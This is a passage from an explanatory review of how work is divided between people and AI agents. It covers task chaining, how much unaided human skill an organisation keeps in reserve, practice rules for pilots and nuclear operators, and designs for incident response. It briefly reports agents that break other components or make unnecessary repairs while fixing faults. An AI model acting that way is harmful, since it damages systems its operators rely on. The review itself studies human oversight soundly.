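| AI does steps in unbroken runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in random orders | Average run of 1.16 steps, compared with 1.09 in random orders |
| AI is more likely to do a step if it does the one before or after | Yes, by 4 to 6 percentage points | Too few comparable steps to test |
| AI does fewer steps where the ones it could do are scattered | No clear effect | Yes |

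The neighbour effect comes from comparing similar tasks in different occupations. It was about 11 points before the researchers adjusted for type of occupation or activity. They found no clear effect when AI did a step two places away.

GPT-5-mini chose the order of the tasks, which is an obvious weakness. If it put similar tasks side by side, and AI tends to do similar tasks, runs of AI tasks would appear even if nobody worked in that order. The researchers therefore gave it 345 shuffled parts of the business processes. It put 70% of neighbouring steps in the right order, compared with 50% by chance, and reproduced the whole sequence in 24% of cases. They also tested it on records of 215,715 real cases, including hospital treatment for sepsis and loan applications, and it ordered 79% of pairs correctly. Some mistakes came from misleading labels. For example, it put "Request Payment" first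 in a travel expenses process, when that was nearly the last step.

Ten differently worded prompts led to the same conclusions, so the order seems imperfect but informative. A more basic problem is that O\*NET lists the things people do in an occupation, and some of them may never form a sequence.

The result about scattered steps appears only in the business processes. Demirer and colleagues think this is because the order of steps is reliable there, which is plausible, but the information about AI there is much more limited. For each standard deviation increase in fragmentation, the estimated share of steps AI does falls by 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations. The effect stays negative however close a match the researchers require, but its size varies a good deal.

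As Demirer and colleagues stress, these are associations and don't show that automating one step causes another to be automated. AI use clusters as the model predicts, but the conversations can't show whether anyone skipped a check, so they provide little evidence about whether companies are leaving intermediate steps unchecked to save money. Two neighbouring tasks count as a run if AI does both, even if a person reads the output after each one, and the conversations may come from different people. The conversations are also with a chatbot, and agents that work for hours may produce much longer runs.

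### What the model leaves out

In the model, the person's check always reveals whether the chain has failed. But if the invoice agent had left out every invoice from before 2019, a person glancing at the finished file might not have noticed. Demirer and colleagues do consider that a longer chain may take longer to check. In the three-step example, the final check takes four minutes, and it could take about nine before chaining became worse than giving each step to whoever does it better. However, spending longer on the final check doesn't help if the output doesn't show what went wrong earlier.

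In the model, failed attempts also do no harm beyond the time they take. That assumption is reasonable for drafts of a report, but not for an agent that might email customers on each attempt. The list of steps is fixed too, so the model doesn't include new steps that agents create, such as approving access to a database.

In the clustered four-step example, the time a step takes by hand doesn't depend on who did the steps before it. Letting AI do the first two steps saves the person less than four minutes. If skipping those steps made each of the hard steps two minutes slower, the saving would disappear.

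The model also leaves out skill loss. The skills a job requires can change, but a person who only checks C for two years remains as good at B as before. In the model, an automated step requires no human skill, so a company that followed the model over the long run would stop paying for people who know how to do that step. This would look like a pure saving until the AI was unavailable or got the step wrong in a new way.

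The model also leaves out the value of a job worth doing. In it, an hour of checking one output over and over costs the company the same as an hour of interesting work that needs the same skills. Hackman and Oldham expected meaningful work, responsibility and knowledge of results to improve the quality of people's work and reduce absence and resignations. If they were right, a company that ignores whether the leftover steps form a coherent job may underestimate its costs.

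## How much unaided skill should an organisation keep in reserve?

Programmers keep the ability to diagnose faults without an agent only if they sometimes do so. An agent would usually have done that work faster, so practice reduces the company's output today. The company benefits only if the agent later breaks down or can't handle a case. Bainbridge thought the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, but she didn't work out how much a company should spend. Researchers have recently modelled that decision.

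### What practice costs

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that decides how much work to pass through a person instead of leaving it to the AI alone. They call this engagement, and it includes doing tasks by hand, reviewing closely and having the AI hand over more cases.

Let α be the share of tasks the AI gets right when it is working, *s* the share the person gets right alone, and *h* the level of engagement, from 0 to 1. While the AI works, the share of tasks done correctly is

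α + δ*h*(*s* − α)

where δ is how strongly the person's involvement changes the result. When the AI fails, the share is just *s*. Suppose the AI gets 90 tasks in 100 right, the person gets 70 right, and δ is 0.5. Engagement of one half then lowers output from 90 correct tasks to 85. A firm that cared only about this month's output would give no practice to anyone who was worse than the AI.

A firm that looks further ahead might accept the loss. In the model, people lose skill when the AI does the work, and they gain skill when they are engaged and the AI sometimes fails, because the failures make them work alone. Their skill stays level when

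*h* = γ/(φπ + γ)

where π is the chance that the AI fails, γ is the rate at which people lose skill, and φ is the rate at which they learn. The middle column below uses the rates from one of Singh and colleagues' own examples (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5).

| How often the AI fails | Engagement needed if people learn only from failures | Engagement needed if checking correct work teaches half as much |
|---|---|---|
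| 45% | 57% | 45% |
| 10% | 86% | 52% |
| 1% | 98% | 54% |

Workers need more practice when the AI is more reliable, but the firm has less reason to pay for that practice because it will seldom need the skill. If the AI gets better at its tasks but fails just as often, the firm's incentive to pay for practice doesn't change, at least if workers can't leave for another employer.

The 98% figure is hard to take literally, since a company that passed nearly all its work through people would have little need for the AI. It assumes that people learn nothing from checking work that turns out to be correct. *The Institutional Window* (2026) uses the same formula but assumes they learn something from it, which produces the right-hand column. If people learn half as much from checking correct work as from handling a failure, the AI's reliability makes little difference.

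*The Institutional Window* puts the real value of checking an AI's work near zero. It cites an experiment in which inexperienced readers of medical images saw their accuracy fall from 79.7% to 19.8% when an AI suggested ratings. The experiment shows how badly a suggestion can mislead people, but it doesn't measure what they learn from checking. How much they learn probably depends on how much of the thinking they do themselves.

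Singh and colleagues also ask who should get the practice. If workers can't leave, the firm concentrates practice on the least skilled, who have the most to learn and whose wages rise least as they improve. If workers can leave, the firm may lose the skill it has paid for. But skilled workers may choose an employer partly for what the job will teach them, which gives the firm a reason to keep them in practice. When workers care little about learning, the firm provides less practice than it would if they couldn't leave.

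The model covers only two periods, and it assumes that anyone at least as good as the AI never loses skill. That assumption seems too optimistic, given the pilots who struggled without their flight computer.

### A better checker, a weaker reserve

In that model, a person's skill matters for later output only when the AI fails. Gan and Gan model a situation closer to code review, where people and an automated checker look for the same kind of error and both contribute all the time. They define "verification capacity" as the ability of an organisation's people to detect such errors without the checker.

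The organisation has evidence from basic tests that need no expertise, from its people's skill and from the checker. More evidence means fewer missed errors. But once the checker finds nearly all of them, extra skill has little left to add. Gan and Gan write this condition as

∂²*m*/∂*K*∂*G* > 0

where *m* is the chance of missing an error while the checker works, *K* is people's skill and *G* is how informative the checker is. More skill always lowers *m*. The condition means that it lowers *m* by less when the checker is better.

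Putting two levels of skill into their formula shows the size of the effect. At both levels, people and the checker together wrongly reject 5% of good work.

| People's skill | Errors detected with a weak checker | Errors detected with a strong checker | Errors detected with no checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.48) | 53% | 99.3% | 21.5% |
| High (5.12) | 86.8% | 99.9% | 75.0% |

High skill raises detection by about 34 percentage points with the weak checker, but by less than one point with the strong one. An organisation that weighs the cost of practice against the harm from errors therefore keeps high skill in the first case and low skill in the second. It detects 86.8% of errors with the weak checker and 99.3% with the strong one. But when the checker first fails after a long period of working well, the organisation that had the weak checker still detects 75.0% of errors, while the one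 that had the strong checker detects 21.5%. People with no training in the task would detect about 13%.

In the model, the second organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from the errors it misses, so it hasn't been careless. Over the long run it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weak checker. It does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41.3% on average and the other misses 23.0%. Most of the danger comes at the start of an interruption, because both organisations begin rebuilding skill as soon as the checker fails, and after ten periods the gap is down to about six percentage points.

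These numbers are illustrative, because Gan and Gan chose the inputs instead of estimating them from real organisations. They assume that people lose 15% of their skill per period and that the checker is out of action a fifth of the time, usually for several periods in a row. A commercial service that was down that often would lose customers, but an interruption in the model can also mean that the work has moved outside what the checker can handle. They also assume that everyone notices the failure at once and that errors are no more common while the checker is out. If a software update disabled the checker and introduced new bugs, a small reserve would be more dangerous than the model suggests.

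The main condition can also fail, because some tools make expertise more valuable, such as one that produces a detailed record only an expert can interpret. Even in Gan and Gan's formula, skill and the checker can reinforce each other if the organisation tolerates a false alarm rate of less than about 2.3% and is catching fewer than half the errors. Gan and Gan propose testing whether real organisations behave as the model predicts by giving teams a checking tool in random order and regularly measuring what each team can detect without it.

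### The lowest average cost or a guaranteed minimum

An organisation that minimises its average cost gives little weight to a rare failure, even if the first day of that failure would be very bad. It could instead set a minimum level of unaided skill, such as staff being able to detect at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails.

In the illustration, this minimum adds no cost with the weak or middling checker, because the organisation already keeps enough skill. With the strong checker, it raises the cost per period by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807, which is still well below the 1.203 with the middling checker. So in this example, a company could buy the strong checker, pay for the practice out of the savings and have some left over.

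Companies may not choose to keep a minimum level of unaided skill on their own, because customers often suffer much of the harm from an error. With the middling checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it. A customer or regulator might therefore want to write the minimum into a contract or rule.

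During an interruption, reviewers can also flag work more readily. If the organisation with the strong checker accepts false alarms on 20% of good work instead of 5%, its initial detection rate rises from 21.5% to 50.6% without any extra skill. Reviewers would send back four times as much good work, which a company could probably tolerate for a week but not for a year.

### Lasting until the training works

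If a company starts training people only after the checker fails, they can keep losing skill until the training takes effect. Gan and Gan work out how much skill an organisation needs at the start to get through that interval.

Suppose the task requires a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure. The organisation has to cover the decision it faces now and the next three. If it starts with exactly 1, it falls below the requirement by the second decision. To have 1 left at the fourth, after three losses of 10%, it needs to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372.

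| Decision | Starting with 1 | Starting with 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| One period later | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| Two periods later | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| Three periods later | 0.729 | 1.000 |

In general, if a share *q* of skill survives each period and training takes *L* periods to add skill, the organisation must start with 1/*q*^(*L*−1) times the required level. Slower training therefore requires a larger reserve. If training took 12 periods instead of four, the organisation would need to start with about 3.2 times the required level.

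The figure assumes that no training is already under way, that the interruption lasts the whole time, and that working without the checker doesn't restore any skill. The last assumption is probably too pessimistic for experienced people, who tend to relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. The loss rate and the length of a period are also invented.

A reserve of 1.372 is measured in how well people can tell bad work from good, so it doesn't mean hiring 37% more reviewers. If we combine this calculation with the earlier illustration, an organisation with just enough skill to detect half the errors without its checker would detect about 41% after three 10% losses of skill.

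To use any of this, a company has to measure what its people can do. Gan and Gan suggest choosing a specific kind of error, planting examples of it in work otherwise known to be sound, and having reviewers look for them with and without the checker. For the invoice company, the error might be a change that silently drops some customers' records. The test has to include clean work, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

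A test with 100 flawed and 100 clean cases can show whether an organisation is far below its target, but it's too imprecise to detect the skill lost in a single period. A company that ran one small test a year might therefore not notice a slow decline until it was large.

### Rules that require practice

Some regulators set a minimum amount of practice. *Conditions of licenses*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires nuclear power plant operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to the job. Gan and Gan add that operators take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

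The shifts keep operators familiar with the plant but may give them little practice with faults. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a shift counts if the operator holds a position on the crew that requires a licence. An operator could meet the minimum by supervising a reactor that ran perfectly for 56 hours, so practice with emergencies has to come mostly from the simulator.

Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification*. They can make them in an approved simulator, and the rule doesn't say that they must fly by hand. Pilots who miss the minimum have to make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. For relief pilots on international routes, catching up in a simulator has long been a routine chore,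 according to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*

A rule about landings doesn't show whether pilots are keeping up their manual flying in general. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, encouraged them to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), from the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA could not tell whether airlines had done so. Auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines, and only two analysed how often their pilots used the autopilot. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure.

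Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers told the auditors that its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. Pilots didn't necessarily fly by hand in tests either. A pilot who examined others for the FAA said that most of them switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making a mistake while being graded.

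Asking pilots wouldn't have settled the matter either. In a 2010 study cited by the auditors, 80% of 30 experienced airline pilots said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. But when they used only basic instruments, they averaged between 2.4 and 3.2 out of 5 on manoeuvres for which the FAA's standard was 4.

The rules have since become more specific. *Pilots*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, now requires airline pilots to practise several manoeuvres by hand in a full flight simulator every 24 months. Nearly all the 747 pilots Casner and colleagues tested had trouble with one of these, flying without reliable airspeed readings. The rule guarantees some practice at that task, but two years is a long gap for a skill that depends on recent use.

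A company that wanted similar rules for reviewers could require them to make a certain number of unaided diagnoses each quarter and take regular tests on planted errors. Anyone who fell short would return to reviewing under supervision. The company should count diagnoses rather than hours logged in as a reviewer. With only the hours, it would know as little about unaided diagnosis as the FAA knew about hand-flying.

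The European Union's AI Act is much less specific. As Gan and Gan describe it, Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of the tendency to trust them too much. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how those people keep their competence when AI does the routine work, or how anyone would check that they could do the work without it.

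There is a reasonable case for leaving this open, since the Act covers many kinds of work and no single number of hours would suit them all. An overseer who has lost the necessary skill arguably no longer meets the requirements of Article 26 anyway. But without a test or a record of practice, neither the employer nor a regulator would know when an overseer had lost that skill.

### When a company can let a skill go

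For some skills, the right reserve is zero. Gan and Gan accept this where the organisation has another way to protect itself in time, such as delaying the decision, suspending the service, using a second checker or bringing in outside experts.

The invoice company could switch off its new download feature for a week. Customers would be annoyed, but they would still have their invoices. Payroll is harder to suspend because employees need their pay on Friday. So the company might reasonably let its programmers forget how the download feature works, but make sure somebody can still run payroll by hand.

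A second checker helps only if it doesn't fail in the same way as the first. Two AI models that rely on the same incorrect reference document will approve the same mistake. Outside experts have a similar weakness. If thousands of companies use one agent and it fails for all of them at once, they will all call the same few contractors, who may also have been using the agent for years.

American nuclear rules make a related distinction. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* puts a new reactor in a separate class if, among other things, it can meet the safety criteria in an accident "without reliance upon human action". This class has its own rules for operators, but the Code still requires enough staff to monitor the reactor continually, and they must be able to shut it down immediately.

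The fixed number of shifts doesn't apply to new reactors outside that class either, if they are licensed under the same 2026 rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Training, examination, and proficiency program* lets each plant use its own way of keeping operators proficient if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves it. That could suit each plant better than a fixed number of shifts, provided the regulator can judge whether a proposal is good enough.

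### Practising on simulated faults

People can maintain a skill without doing the routine work through which they first learned it. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical education in which simulation combined with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training. In their illustration, the organisation with the strong checker keeps no routine practice but still pays for a little training, because training is the cheaper way to get the first few units of skill.

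The simulated cases have to resemble the ones people will face. The FAA's auditors describe a 2013 NASA study that tested pilots on abnormal events both in the predictable form common in airline training and in a less predictable form closer to a real flight. The study found that responses practised in training might not carry over well to real flights. Similarly, a programmer who knows that every Tuesday exercise contains one date error has a much easier task than one who must work out whether there is an error and what kind it is.

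A software company can save an exact copy of a program from before a repair and give someone else the real fault to practise on, which is cheaper and more faithful than any cockpit simulator. But the company must regularly update its collection of saved faults, because agents may write code in a different style and make different mistakes from the people who caused the old faults. The new nuclear rules impose a similar duty on plants that use simulators for training. These plants must test their simulators for as long as they are in use, and promptly correct or justify any differences from the real plant.

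### Proofs instead of reviewers

Companies might also need less human skill because people would have less to check. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI should prove its code correct instead of having people review it. A proof is a chain of logical steps from the code to a stated property, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. The AI can make any number of mistakes while looking for a proof, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the AI has to try again.

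Formally verifying ordinary software used to cost too much. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. Kleppmann predicted that AI would make proofs much cheaper, so companies could verify far more of their software.

Proofs also avoid much of the problem in Gan and Gan's model. A proof stays valid when the AI that wrote it is unavailable, and anyone can rerun the proof checker. People would need the skill to write proofs unaided only if they had to change the code while the AI was unavailable, since the changed code would need a new proof.

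But a proof covers only the property that somebody stated. An AI might prove, for example, that the invoice feature can't crash with a memory error, and that proof would hold even if the agent had left out every invoice from before 2019. To rule out that mistake, someone would have had to state that the file must contain all of a customer's invoices, whatever their date format. The company could then let its programmers lose some skill at reading code line by line, as long as they still knew enough about invoices to write that requirement.

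## How else could the work be divided?

A company that wants its people to stay capable can pay for practice, and it can also divide the everyday work differently. Suppose the invoice feature is now live, and an engineer and an AI agent keep it running. When downloads slow down or fail, which engineers call an incident, monitoring software raises an alert. Someone then has to find out what is affected, work out the cause, fix the problem and check that the fix worked. They should also update the runbook, a document that describes how to diagnose and fix known problems.

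In a hypothetical month with 100 incidents, 80 have known faults that take an engineer 15 minutes each, and the other 20 have unusual faults that take 90 minutes each. An engineer who did everything by hand would spend 50 hours on them.

| Division of work | What the engineer does | What the agent does | Engineer's hours per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover principle | Fixes the 20 unusual faults after the agent has failed | Fixes the 80 known faults | 30 |
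| Human role first | Keeps the steps that maintain important knowledge | Supports those steps and takes over others | Depends on the assessment |
| Some whole tasks | Takes every tenth incident from start to finish, plus any others the agent can't fix | Handles the rest | 32 |
| Taking turns | Handles every incident one week in eight, and only unusual faults in between | Fixes known faults in the other seven weeks | 32.5 |
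| Machine as adviser | Decides what to do in all 100 incidents | Investigates, suggests and criticises | 50, minus what the advice saves |
| Full automation | Nothing, if it works | Everything | 0 |

These figures are invented, and they leave out the time an engineer spends checking the agent or catching up on what it did.

### Design the person's role first

Work psychologists in Zurich developed KOMPASS, a method for designing automated factories. Grote, Waefler and colleagues (2002) explain in *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool* that KOMPASS rejects the leftover principle, the comparison of people with machines, and allocation by cost. They object that the leftover and cost principles make people's jobs accidental by-products of technical design. They add that comparing people with machines can leave people with the impossible monitoring task that Bainbridge described.

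Designers using KOMPASS assess the work at three levels: whether people can understand, predict and influence the automated process; whether each person has a complete task that involves planning and offers chances to learn; and whether the group can deal with disturbances where they arise. They start by organising the project and analysing the existing work, then discuss their approach to the design, and only then set requirements for the technology. In the invoice service, they might decide that the engineer must be able to take over halfway through a repair, and then require an agent that allows it.

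This is hard to do with a finished product. Grote and colleagues acknowledge that earlier projects of this kind often had to fit the organisation around technology that somebody had already chosen. Most companies that buy an agent are probably in the same position.

The evidence for KOMPASS is thin. In *Human-Centred Collaborative System Supporting JIT Delivery in Manufacturing*, Černetič and Blatnik (2005) spent more than a year using an extended version to evaluate how a Slovenian maker of electricity meters ordered about 360 components from its suppliers. They scored each criterion by its importance and by how well the system met it, and concluded that a more flexible division of work between people and machines offered the most room for improvement. But the final scores came from an interview with the staff who developed and maintained the software, and the study did not measure whether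 a better score leads to better work. Černetič and Blatnik also complained that far too few companies had adopted such methods.

*Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role* (Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that applies the same idea to AI. Designers first observe and interview experienced people to learn how they do the task. They then list what AI could do in each part of it, describe the job that would be left for a person, and rate that job. They revise the division until the job is acceptable, and only then design the interface, because a good interface can't fix a role that nobody could perform.

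Two of the ratings cover knowledge and learning. A job scores low on knowledge if the person rarely uses what they need to know, and high if they use it continually. It scores low on learning if the person gets little direct experience, and high if they get direct experience, can reflect on it, and can test new ideas in practice.

Zinsli and colleagues illustrate this with a fictitious company that designs heating and ventilation systems. The staff analyse the data from each building without AI, although AI could do it, because they would otherwise lose the knowledge they need to judge a design. When they plan a system, the staff suggest why an option might work, and the AI lists the evidence for and against. In the invoice service, the engineer could similarly propose a cause for each unusual fault and have the agent look for evidence. Letting the agent name the cause first would probably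 score low on knowledge.

The method requires workshops with psychologists as well as engineers and AI specialists, and the company gives up some automation. Zinsli and colleagues are still evaluating it in a project on power grids, railways and air traffic. Nobody has yet shown that jobs with high ratings keep people more skilled than jobs with low ratings. *The generative paradox* (2026) also proposes treating the skill people retain as an outcome of how work is divided, but warns that no single score captures this skill, because someone may understand an AI's result but be unable to reconstruct it.

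### Give people some whole tasks

An older alternative comes from British coal mines. Grote and colleagues describe how researchers from the Tavistock Institute investigated why productivity had fallen after mines introduced new machinery. Before the change, small groups of miners with many skills organised their own work, and the mine paid them for all the coal that three shifts brought out of their section. The mines replaced these groups with larger, specialised shifts, each paid for its own part of the work. When something went wrong in one part, miners on the other shifts had neither the skills nor the incentive to help. The researchers blamed this for most of the lost productivity, although the machinery, the groups and the pay had all changed at the same time.

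Later designers proposed dividing work by product instead of by stage. A furniture factory, for example, could have one team make tables from start to finish and another make chairs. In the invoice service, the engineer could look after all of one part of the software, including its dull faults, while the agent looked after another. Or the engineer could take every tenth incident before anyone knew whether it was easy. On average, these would include eight known faults and two unusual ones.

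Those eight known faults would take the engineer two hours a month. If the agent fixes a known fault in two minutes, leaving eight of them to the engineer also adds 104 minutes of disruption for customers. The company could reduce this by giving the engineer incidents that affect few customers, and it wouldn't need to wake anyone to handle them.

*AI and jobs* (2025) describes a telemarketing trial that gives some idea of what happens when a company divides every task by stage. Researchers randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales staff, who worked with or without a chatbot. The chatbot did the repetitive work of finding interested customers, and the staff then tried to persuade them. This was more efficient overall, but less skilled staff took longer because the chatbot had filtered out the uninterested customers and left these staff with harder cases. The staff without a chatbot did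 the whole job, so the trial also shows that giving people whole tasks can be less efficient.

An easier compromise is to let AI do one part of a job and then review its output against the goal of the whole task. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) recommends this review, warning that handing one part to AI makes that part more efficient but can leave it fitting badly with the rest. The review may catch a bad fit, but the reviewer still gets no practice at the part the AI did.

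Nobody seems to have published a field trial that compares splitting every task between people and AI agents with assigning whole tasks to one or the other. Under this proposal, experienced engineers would take easy faults too, so it differs from sending those faults to juniors for training.

### Take turns

Under adaptive automation, control passes back and forth between person and machine during the work. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues tested this in the early 1990s for a US Navy programme. Morrison (1993) collected the programme's results in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*.

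They first measured how badly people monitor automation. Participants in a simulated flight steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine, and they had to catch any engine faults the system missed. Non-pilots detected more than 75% of faults when they monitored the engine themselves, but only about 32% when the system did. The drop was apparent after about 20 minutes. Experienced pilots did better overall, but their detection rate also fell, from about 70% to 55%.

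In the main experiment, 18 people who weren't pilots did three half-hour sessions. During the first 40 minutes, they detected about 35% of the faults that the automation missed. One group then monitored the engine without the automation for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been detecting too few faults did this. A third group left the automation on throughout.

After the automation took over again, the first two groups detected about 62% of the faults it missed, while the third detected about 30%. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) later reported the same significant improvement. The benefit shrank over the rest of the experiment, but in another study a second manual turn, half an hour after the first, kept detection higher than before either turn. Pilots also benefited.

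Switching too often may do harm. In one test, people switched on automatic steering three to ten times in 20 minutes, or a computer did so on the same schedule. An early analysis suggested that performance got worse with more switches, though the decline seemed smaller when people chose when to switch.

These are large effects from a change that is easy to make, and random faults in an automated system are a reasonable stand-in for an agent's mistakes. But the experiments only measured how well people monitored the system over an hour or two. They don't show whether people would keep the skill to diagnose an unusual fault, or whether an engineer needs a turn every day or every two months. Nobody appears to have tested planned turns with AI agents in a real workplace.

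Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. She added that companies that found this laughable would have to provide simulators. Some operators wanted the practice. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

Working without the agent one week in eight would take about two and a half hours of an engineer's time a month at the invoice company, and repairs would be slower that week. The company would also have to stop engineers from quietly asking the agent for help.

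Some agent systems already hand work back to people, but only after failures. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair network faults in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. If the agents fail too often at one kind of incident, the system automatically reduces their authority over it. If failures rise across all kinds, the whole system can go back to only giving advice. Engineers may then get a lot of work at once, including kinds they haven't done for months. Planned turns would give them some recent practice beforehand.

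### Let the machine advise or criticise

In the last part of her paper, Bainbridge considers keeping the person in charge and having the computer help. She sees problems with most forms of help. If a person only follows the computer's exact instructions, the computer might as well carry them out itself. People who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out the actions for themselves, and they get no practice at thinking. Even a very clear display may have a drawback, because people remember information better when they have had to work out what it means.

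She was more favourable to computers that catch people's mistakes, provided that they generally check an action's effects rather than require one fixed procedure. In the invoice service, the agent could warn an engineer that restarting a server would interrupt 200 downloads, regardless of how the engineer had decided to restart it. A computer could also take over some decisions when the person is busy, as long as the person knows which ones. Otherwise, she wrote, the arrangement has the same problems as a human team in which nobody is sure who is responsible for what.

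Companies have tried using modern AI as the advising machine. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) studied this for 17 weeks in a team of eight engineers at Amazon Web Services. For each new incident, an agent consulted the runbook, searched the system's records and posted an assessment, usually within about 36 seconds. The engineers decided what to do. In the second half of the study, another agent compared the assessment with what had solved the problem and suggested additions to the runbook.

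The engineers liked the system and wanted to keep it. During the first eight weeks the runbook grew by 23%, to about 75,700 words. The engineers had also complained that the runbook was poorly organised and not specific enough, and D'Antonio and Xie found no clear sign that either problem had improved.

They also report that incidents took less time to resolve after the third week, but the improvement didn't last. Their weekly figures work out to an average of 4.2 days per automatic alert in the first phase and 4.7 in the second. Many things affect resolution times, and the study had no control group, so the 232 incidents don't show whether the agent made the team faster or slower. D'Antonio and Xie also didn't test the engineers' unaided skill.

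Other deployments also leave the decisions to people. *Help Without Being Asked* (2026) describes Vigil, which offers answers while people handle support requests on a Chinese cloud platform and learns from how they resolve them. Vigil does not yet take actions itself, which its developers leave to future work. Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics, built an AI that reviews clinicians' decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians used an early version in only about 60% of visits. Penda then redesigned it to run in the background and check the record at set points, such as after the clinician notes the patient's main complaint.

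Based on research on skill, people probably keep more practice when an AI agent waits for their own judgement before critiquing it than when it gives advice first, but these deployments don't include a comparison of the two.

Many developers seem to want this division. In the survey *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), 40.6% of respondents wanted AI to help them understand an incident, for example by identifying which services it affected and which recent changes might have caused it. They did not want AI to repair a live service without human oversight.

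The drawback is the engineer's time. Handing all the known faults to the agent saves 20 of the engineer's 50 hours. Advice would have to shorten the engineer's work by an average of 40% across all incidents to save as much.

### Automate the whole job

If the agent handled every incident from start to finish, the engineer would have no leftover steps. Bainbridge accepted full automation for failures that develop within seconds, because people cannot understand them in time. If a reliable automatic response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

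Malik's system comes close to full automation for some kinds of incident. One agent classifies the problem, a second plans a repair, a third carries it out, and a fourth checks the result and undoes the repair if it didn't work. Malik, who works at Azure, reports that the agents resolve over 90% of incidents with well-understood causes, in minutes instead of hours. According to Malik, they make unnecessary repairs in less than 5% of cases, and none of those repairs affected customers. Malik doesn't say how many incidents these rates are based on, so it is hard to tell how rare a serious mistake would be.

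Engineers still get unfamiliar failures and incidents that the agents aren't confident about. This still follows the leftover principle, but it applies to whole incidents, so engineers at least have a complete problem to solve. The system also learns its procedures partly by watching engineers, so their work on a new fault can help the agents handle it next time. But engineers would see fewer and fewer ordinary faults, and seeing those faults is how they learned what normal behaviour looks like.

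Agents don't yet do as well on a wider range of faults. *Incident-Arena* (2026) tested them on 20 tasks in which researchers deliberately broke real open-source software while it was handling traffic. The best setup passed 64.3% of the time. Agents failed by misdiagnosing the fault, repairing only part of it, or breaking something else. At the best setup's success rate, about seven of the invoice service's 20 unusual faults would still need a person each month.

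*A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes lack of experience as another weakness of current agents. It compares them to a new engineer hired for a single incident, because they start each incident without the knowledge that human operators build up. This looks fixable, though, since the agents at Amazon could look up their earlier responses and Azure's procedures are a kind of shared memory.

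Bainbridge expected people to remain in automated systems for reasons other than ability, since some operations aren't worth the cost of automating and the public may refuse to accept a dangerous system with no human in it. Neither reason applies strongly to invoice downloads. If the company can tolerate an outage until somebody repairs the agent, it could reasonably automate the whole job. People would still have to maintain the agent and decide what the service should do, but those could be proper jobs.

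### Should designers still ask who does what?

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Sidney Dekker and David Woods reject the usual methods of dividing work, which rely on the substitution principle, because automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. The title mocks lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Dekker and Woods think the better question about people and machines is "How do we make them get along together?"

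For the invoice service, that question would draw attention to what happens between the steps, which a table of who does what can leave out. Examples are whether the engineer learns which causes the agent has ruled out when it gives up on a fault, and whether the engineer can stop a repair without leaving the system half changed.

Critics reply that designers still have to assign the steps. Lintern argues that anyone who wants to influence engineers can't abandon function allocation, and Sheridan has pointed out that nobody had yet worked out what human–machine cooperation means in terms useful to humans. Before an AI agent starts work, somebody has to decide whether it may restart a server or change the customer database. A company that never discusses who does what still makes that decision through its permission settings.

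*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) recommends a more explicit rule, which gives agents the steps they can readily carry out by writing a program and gives people the steps that are hard to program, on which people were more accurate. The rule is easy to apply, but it judges each step separately, which Dekker and Woods object to. It works better as a first draft. A designer could then follow an actual incident through the draft and change the division wherever the engineer would lack something they need. *Function allocation in complex systems* (2013) similarly recommends making the division of work an explicit early stage of design and involving the people who will use the system.

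### Why companies return to the leftover principle

In the invoice example, giving the engineer some whole tasks or regular turns takes only two or three more hours a month than the leftover principle. Companies still have reasons to refuse. The extra hours and slower repairs show up in this month's figures, while the benefit may not appear until the agent fails, perhaps years later. Customers can see which service recovers faster, but not which company's engineers could cope without an agent. If a rival gives up the practice and cuts its price, the careful company may have to follow, unless a contract or regulation holds both to the same minimum.

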